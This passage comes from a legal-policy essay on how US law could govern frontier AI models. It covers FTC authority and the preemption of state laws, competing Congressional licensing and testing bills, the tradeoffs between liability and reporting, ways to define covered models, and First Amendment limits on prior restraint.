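Capozzi replies that judges also interpret the statute when they review a rule, so their involvement can't be the difference. He argues that a court should look at the full power an agency claims, not just its effect on one defendant. In *West Virginia*, for example, the justices considered what else the EPA could do under its theory.

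Capozzi's reasoning is stronger than the precedents he cites. In the oldest, from 1897, railway regulators sued to enforce rates they had set for the future, which resembles rulemaking much more than an ordinary lawsuit does. In a 1958 case about passports, the Supreme Court relied heavily on the freedom to travel. A 2006 case on assisted suicide concerned a published interpretation of a drug law. None of these cases involved an agency accusing a company of breaking a broad standard like section 5. Capozzi's best recent example is a 2023 Fifth Circuit decision for Tesla in a dispute over union T-shirts, but the doctrine was only one of that court's reasons.

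Still, it would be strange if the FTC could impose an industry-wide testing duty through one lawsuit when it couldn't do so by rule. Whether the major questions doctrine applies should depend on the FTC's theory of the case. If the FTC alleges that a developer lied about its testing, it is using its authority as it always has, and the size of the AI industry shouldn't matter. If it alleges that releasing any frontier model without government-approved tests is unfair, a judge has good reason to ask for clearer authority. Even if the doctrine didn't apply, the FTC would have to prove every element of the unfairness test.

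### Overriding state AI laws

President Trump has asked the FTC to use the same language in section 5 against state regulation. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, he gave it 90 days to explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. He singled out Colorado's AI law, which the state has since revised, according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

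The FTC missed the deadline by almost four months. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2–0 to propose its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and it took comments until the end of the month. The Federal Register entry still listed the statement as a proposal in late August, and the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since.

Under the proposal, a company probably deceives users if it secretly steers a model away from the objectives they set or reasonably expect, "absent adequate disclaimers or qualifications" (quoted by Reed Smith). Honest mistakes would not count as deception. According to Mondaq, the FTC would also allow limits that prevent cyberattacks. Other safety refusals should usually be lawful too, because openly declining a request doesn't mislead the user about the answer.

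Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, accepts that consumers deserve to know when a company has designed a system to pursue objectives they wouldn't expect, though he rejects other parts of the statement. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which answers are accurate enough. It also fears that officials could use such a vague policy to informally pressure developers.

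The FTC's next step is its weakest. The FTC (2026) argues that a law like Colorado's original one forces companies to alter their outputs, so federal law overrides it "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, had objected in March, before the FTC published its proposal, that section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law". Federal law can still override a state law if a company can't obey both, but the FTC's own reference to disclaimers makes that hard to show. If a state makes a developer adjust a hiring model so that it rejects fewer older applicants, the developer can make the change and tell its customers about it. The two laws would conflict only if the state also required the developer to keep the change secret or lie about it.

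Tech Policy Press observes that the FTC barely argues for overriding state laws and mostly sets out a fairly aggressive theory for policing AI companies itself. A policy statement can't create new legal duties, and since *Loper Bright* a court would decide for itself what section 5 means. If the FTC sued a developer for obeying a state law without disclosing it, the developer could probably settle by adding a disclosure, and the state law would remain in force.

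## The debate over a new statute

Congress could give an agency powers that existing law does not provide. Members wrote many AI bills in 2025 and 2026, but by early December 2026 none of the main ones had become law. Some of the bills would make developers hand over a model for testing, and others would let an official stop a release. The sponsors disagree about which agency should be in charge, which models to cover and whether a developer should ever have to wait for permission.

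### Testing at the Energy Department

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would create a seven-year testing programme at the Department of Energy for any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, weights and training data. It could not deploy the system unless it complied, and publishing an open-source system would count as deployment. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

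Under the programme, officials would test the system and report on its risks, but a developer that cooperated could release the system whatever the results. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) still called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme", because developers would have to supply information or pay the penalty.

The bill could also turn into a licensing law because it doesn't define what taking part involves or how long the tests may last. Suppose officials ask for a model's weights on 1 March and want the developer's engineers to help with tests until 29 April. The developer sends the weights at once and launches the model on 15 March. If a court decided that the developer had to stay in the programme until the tests ended, the developer would owe at least $46 million for the 46 days from 15 March to 29 April. Most companies would delay the launch until the tests ended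 to avoid that risk.

Hawley and Blumenthal meant the tests to lead to more permanent federal oversight. The Secretary of Energy would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for it, including recommendations on licensing. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, arguing that recent attacks by AI agents showed that industry-run tests weren't enough.

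### Warner's two bills

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, proposed the Secure AI Act in July 2026. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A developer that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.

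Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" strong performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition does not include compute.

By late September, Warner had a second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* names two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, as his partners. The bill would create an AI Safety Board and require access to a model 45 days before release, about twice the lead time in the July bill.

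On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if one senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The Senate did not vote, so nobody knows how many senators would have supported the bill.

A fixed period of access is a mild form of prior control. It delays a launch by a known number of days, and officials who dislike the model can't extend it by taking longer over their tests.

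### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed House bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce in charge and make developers do more as they grow:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when deploying it, and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
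- A "large" developer would also have to publish its methods for managing catastrophic risks, follow them, and pay an outside auditor to check every year that it does.
- A "very large" developer would also need an assessment from a private organisation that the government has licensed for this work.

A developer counts as large if, over three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because a developer must meet both conditions, a laboratory that raised $12 billion from investors and spent it all on training would not count as even a large developer if it hadn't yet sold anything. This seems like a mistake, because a company with no customers can still build a dangerous model or have it stolen.

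The government would license the assessors rather than the models. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use by emergency order if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

That power is broader than it sounds. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute, in specified ways, to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", even if the disaster itself could be years away. A Secretary could argue that any model able to help someone make a biological weapon meets this test as soon as its developer finishes training it.

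| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Secure AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Energy Department | NSA, and a new risk board | Commerce Department, with licensed private assessors |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Able, or modifiable, to do dangerous tasks well | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Main duty | Join a testing programme before deployment | Give the NSA access 21 days before release | Publish reports, disclose incidents and, for larger developers, accept audits |
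| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in September 2025, not passed | Introduced in July 2026, not passed | Introduced in July 2026, 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, not passed |

*FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the ordinary penalty under the act. PolicyRisk adds that anyone who violates an emergency order could also face criminal charges.

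### The Senate draft and the Pentagon bill

Cruz has been negotiating his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. They had published no text by mid-September, so what is known comes from leaks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

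The Secretary of Commerce could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The reports describe no penalties. The draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

Cruz and Klobuchar said in late September that they had no agreement, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By November, Cruz was talking about the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

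Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have a narrower bill that would require reports from the Pentagon's AI suppliers. It is the easiest of these proposals to defend in court, but a developer could avoid reporting by not selling to the Pentagon.

### Prospects in the next Congress

All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

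Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. President Trump is the bigger obstacle. In September he suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI because existing law gave the government adequate tools. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if they all voted together.

Democrats also have no clear consensus on which core ideas should go into a final bill or on whether it should override state laws, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go far beyond testing, with a proposal to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced development until Congress creates a federal safety agency.

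### A power to block, with standards and an appeal

In a June 2026 essay quoted by Rozenshtein, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if an outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's new models.

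Rozenshtein drew a similar lesson from the June order. He argued that if the federal government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process for doing it.

The outside assessment that Amodei's proposal requires would have made a difference in June. By the administration's own account, officials acted on a demonstration by one of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic thought the demonstration was trivial. Under the proposal, officials would have needed a finding from a third party, which Anthropic could have read and answered.

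Critics of a blocking power can point to the same episode. In August senators complained in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the department and Anthropic had negotiated the end of the restrictions "outside of public view". A statute would give officials more power than an export letter does, and they might use it against companies they dislike. A federal judge has found that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Every frontier model has some alarming test results, so an official who wanted to punish a developer could usually find one.

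That is a strong argument against a vague law but a weaker one against having a law at all, because the government blocked Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's without a licensing statute, and gave neither company a published standard to meet. A statute with deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal wouldn't stop a determined official from making threats in private, but a developer that refused to give in could at least appeal.

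Careful drafting of a statute is less able to prevent capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it regulates. Amodei runs one of the few companies that could easily afford a licensing process. According to King & Spalding, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly talked to the industry about a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers largely regulate themselves. If the leading developers wrote the tests, they could choose ones that suited their own models.

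Under the FRONTIER Act, the heaviest duties would fall on the richest companies, so they would have less to gain from making the rules expensive. Obernolte and Trahan also tried to keep assessors honest by requiring them to prove their independence from the industry. An assessor would have a reason to be strict, because it would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. But very few developers are large enough to need an assessment, and an assessor with three possible clients would risk losing much of its business if it offended them.

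Government tests may also miss dangerous behaviour. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. If the tests fail, a licence mostly gives the public false confidence. That is an argument for a weaker requirement, such as reporting, that doesn't depend on anyone declaring a model safe.

### Reports and lawsuits instead of permission

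Hawley has since proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act with Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. In September 2026, he was still asking for a vote on the 2025 testing bill.

Liability has advantages over a licence. No official has to predict which model will cause harm, and a careful developer can release its product when it likes. A judge decides the case using evidence of an actual injury. Officials also can't easily use liability to reward their friends, because the victims bring the lawsuits.

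Liability works much less well for the disasters that worry the sponsors most. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model that helps someone cause $1 trillion in damage. The victims can recover at most 5% of their losses from the company, so it has much less reason to prevent that disaster than one it could pay for. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers can also pay only a limited amount.

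Reporting has a similar weakness if it starts only after something goes wrong. Warner thought the Cruz–Klobuchar draft relied too much on disclosing incidents, and said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, "We can't wait to have an incident". His criticism doesn't apply to reports about planned training runs or test results, which could reach the government months before a model's release.

A law that only required reporting would still leave officials without clear power to act on what they learned, except over exports. A developer might report in March that its model can design a virus, then release the model in April as planned. Reporting alone therefore makes sense only if Congress believes that developers will usually hold back a dangerous model once officials know about it.

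### The case against prior approval

Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, and the R Street Institute oppose requiring developers to get approval before release. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, according to Solender. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Cruz once described government guidance on AI as "something out of Orwell". NetChoice, a trade group, generally supported an earlier House proposal but objected that its audits and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets, according to ArcaMax.

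A serious economic argument against licensing is that it delays good products along with bad ones. The harm from this delay is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people a better model would have helped. Officials will be blamed for approving a dangerous model but probably not for rejecting a safe one, which over time pushes a licensing agency towards rejecting models.

Opponents also argue that Chinese companies would gain from any delay, but the effect depends on the delay's length. Twenty-one days is unlikely to decide the race, while a year-long process could leave an American developer a generation behind. Security rules could also protect the American lead by making theft harder, since a foreign rival that steals an American model's weights gets the results of the training without paying for it.

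Trump's claim that existing authorities are adequate is the weakest part of the case. The government can use them to ask for reports, control some exports, set terms for its own purchases and punish deception. None clearly lets an agency stop an American company from selling a dangerous model to other Americans. Someone may reasonably think that no agency should have that power, but that is an argument for leaving the gap in place, and it is misleading to call the present law sufficient.

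Opponents of licensing also have to decide what to do about a model that everyone agrees is dangerous. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act is the obvious compromise, because developers wouldn't need permission in ordinary cases. But the Act's present definition of an emergency is loose, and unless Congress tightens it, the government could end up requiring permission in ordinary cases too.

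### Choosing the models without freezing a number

A licensing law first has to identify the models it covers, and both bills that do this by compute make the threshold difficult to correct. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which is nearly as hard as passing a new law. The threshold of 10^26 operations would already miss some of the best models.

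The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold by rule but not lower it. This restriction undermines the bill's requirement that the Under Secretary take account of better algorithms, which let developers build a dangerous model with less compute. As algorithms improve, the threshold would have to fall to keep covering the same capabilities.

The bill would require developers to count the operations used in the original training and any later fine-tuning together. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to train and 4 × 10^25 to fine-tune would therefore be covered. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal left open whether the two should be combined.

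Warner's capability test avoids the outdated number, but a developer may not know whether a model "could be modified" to do something dangerous until training is finished. Almost any capable model might qualify after enough modification. A better law would define frontier models by the danger they pose, require the agency to write the technical conditions, and set a compute figure only as a starting point. It should expressly let the agency raise, lower or replace that figure. A company would then struggle to argue that a switch from compute to capability tests was a major question that Congress had never considered.

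### An express power and a usable standard

Congress should also grant the power explicitly, by writing that nobody may release a covered model without approval or that a named official may prohibit a release, and by specifying whether the power covers training and internal use. The FRONTIER Act does this for emergency orders. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not make clear whether a developer must wait for its test results before releasing a model, and a court applying the major questions doctrine would probably rule against the government on that point.

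The law also needs a standard for when the official should say no. "Unsafe" and "reasonable" are a start, but Reuters couldn't establish what the Senate negotiators meant by "reasonable". Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor would have to ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. A court could apply this test, and it would satisfy the rule that Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle.

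A definition that weighs a model's benefits against its expected harm could be a surprisingly lenient safety standard. Suppose a model would produce $20 billion in benefits and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives. At $10 million a life, slightly less than federal agencies typically use, that comes to $10 billion, so the model passes. Few voters would accept this result. An assessor might give extra weight to very large disasters, but the definition doesn't require this. If Congress wants to forbid models that pose such a risk, it should set a maximum level of risk instead of weighing harm against benefits.

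Congress also has to decide what to compare the model with when judging the harm it could cause. In June Anthropic argued that other models could find the same software flaws as Fable. That defence would be much less useful under the FRONTIER Act. The bill excludes harm from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if they can find it without using another general-purpose AI model. This stops developers from using each other's models as an excuse, but an official could also block the second company to release a capability and leave the first one alone.

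### Deadlines and appeals

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no appeal clause. A developer could probably still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the bill doesn't exempt the Energy Department from that Act the way Congress exempted export controls. But an ordinary lawsuit can take a year or more, and by then a frontier model may be obsolete.

A usable law would combine a short deadline with fast review. It might give the agency 30 days to decide, allow the model's release if the agency missed the deadline, and require written reasons for a refusal. The developer could then take a refusal straight to an appeals court, which could examine classified evidence in private and rule within weeks. Under such a law, an American company that trained a model in Ohio and sold it only to Americans would need approval, which no current statute requires.

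Congress would need to draft the override of state laws with similar care. The FTC has had to argue that an old ban on deception displaces state AI rules, whereas Congress could specify which state rules its new law replaces. But if a court later struck down the federal power to block unsafe models and left the override in place, developers would be free of both federal and state control over those risks. Congress could prevent this by providing that if a court strikes down either provision, the other also ceases to apply.

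### What drafting cannot cure

Congress can't authorize an agency to violate the First Amendment, however clearly it writes a licensing law. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from speaking until an official approves. If releasing a model is speech, requiring a license to release it looks like a prior restraint.

The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). As a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The government treated publishing encryption code online as an export and required a licence. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations.

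The court then found that the licensing system lacked basic safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication conflicted with national security or foreign policy. They could also leave an application undecided indefinitely, and an applicant couldn't ask a court to review a refusal. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for controlling a computer, so the ordinary rules against censorship shouldn't apply.

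*Bernstein* isn't binding today. The full Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its encryption rules before the court ruled again. The majority had also limited its holding to source code and hadn't decided whether object code gets the same protection. Another appeals court, though, held in 2000 that source code is protected.

The safeguards the judges in *Bernstein* looked for come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films. A censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and prove that the film is unprotected. The Court has demanded less of permit systems that don't depend on content. Congress would still be wise to meet the stricter test, which would require the agency, rather than the developer, to start the court case. The reported Senate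 draft would let the company challenge the government's decision, which may not be enough.

### Code, weights and answers

Good procedure resolves only part of the objection, because a court might decide that the government can't forbid the release at all. The strength of a developer's claim depends largely on what it is releasing. A researcher who posts readable code to explain a training method has a claim very like Bernstein's, while a company that sells access to a chatbot and keeps its weights secret has a weak one, since it isn't publishing the model.

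Publicly posted weights are the hard case. Few people learn anything by reading them, which favours the government, as does *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). In that case, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did when run. An agency could defend a limit on weights in the same way. A developer would reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that a ban on publication stops this research as well as the misuse.

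The government's legal case would be strongest where the developer can still withdraw the model, and less certain where the developer can't. Even under an emergency order, a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already copied. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires the same compliance for an open-source release as for a commercial launch, but a court might well treat the two differently.

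Basing a licence on a model's answers also raises a free speech problem. If an agency refused to approve a model because it gives working instructions for spreading a virus, the government would have a powerful reason for the refusal, and a narrow rule would have a good chance of surviving in court. If the agency refused because the model criticises vaccines, it would be suppressing an opinion and would almost certainly lose. The FRONTIER Act's list of specific harms is safer than a phrase such as "public health or safety", which appears in Warner's definition of a frontier model and could be stretched to cover both refusals if Congress also made it the test for approval.

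Reporting rules and liability raise fewer of these difficulties because neither stops a release in advance, though a developer sued over a model's answers could still raise a free speech defence. Developers could also challenge a duty to publish opinions about a model's risks, since the government would be forcing them to speak in public. A requirement to report confidentially to an agency is easier to defend, especially if it covers only facts such as how much compute the developer used and which tests it ran.
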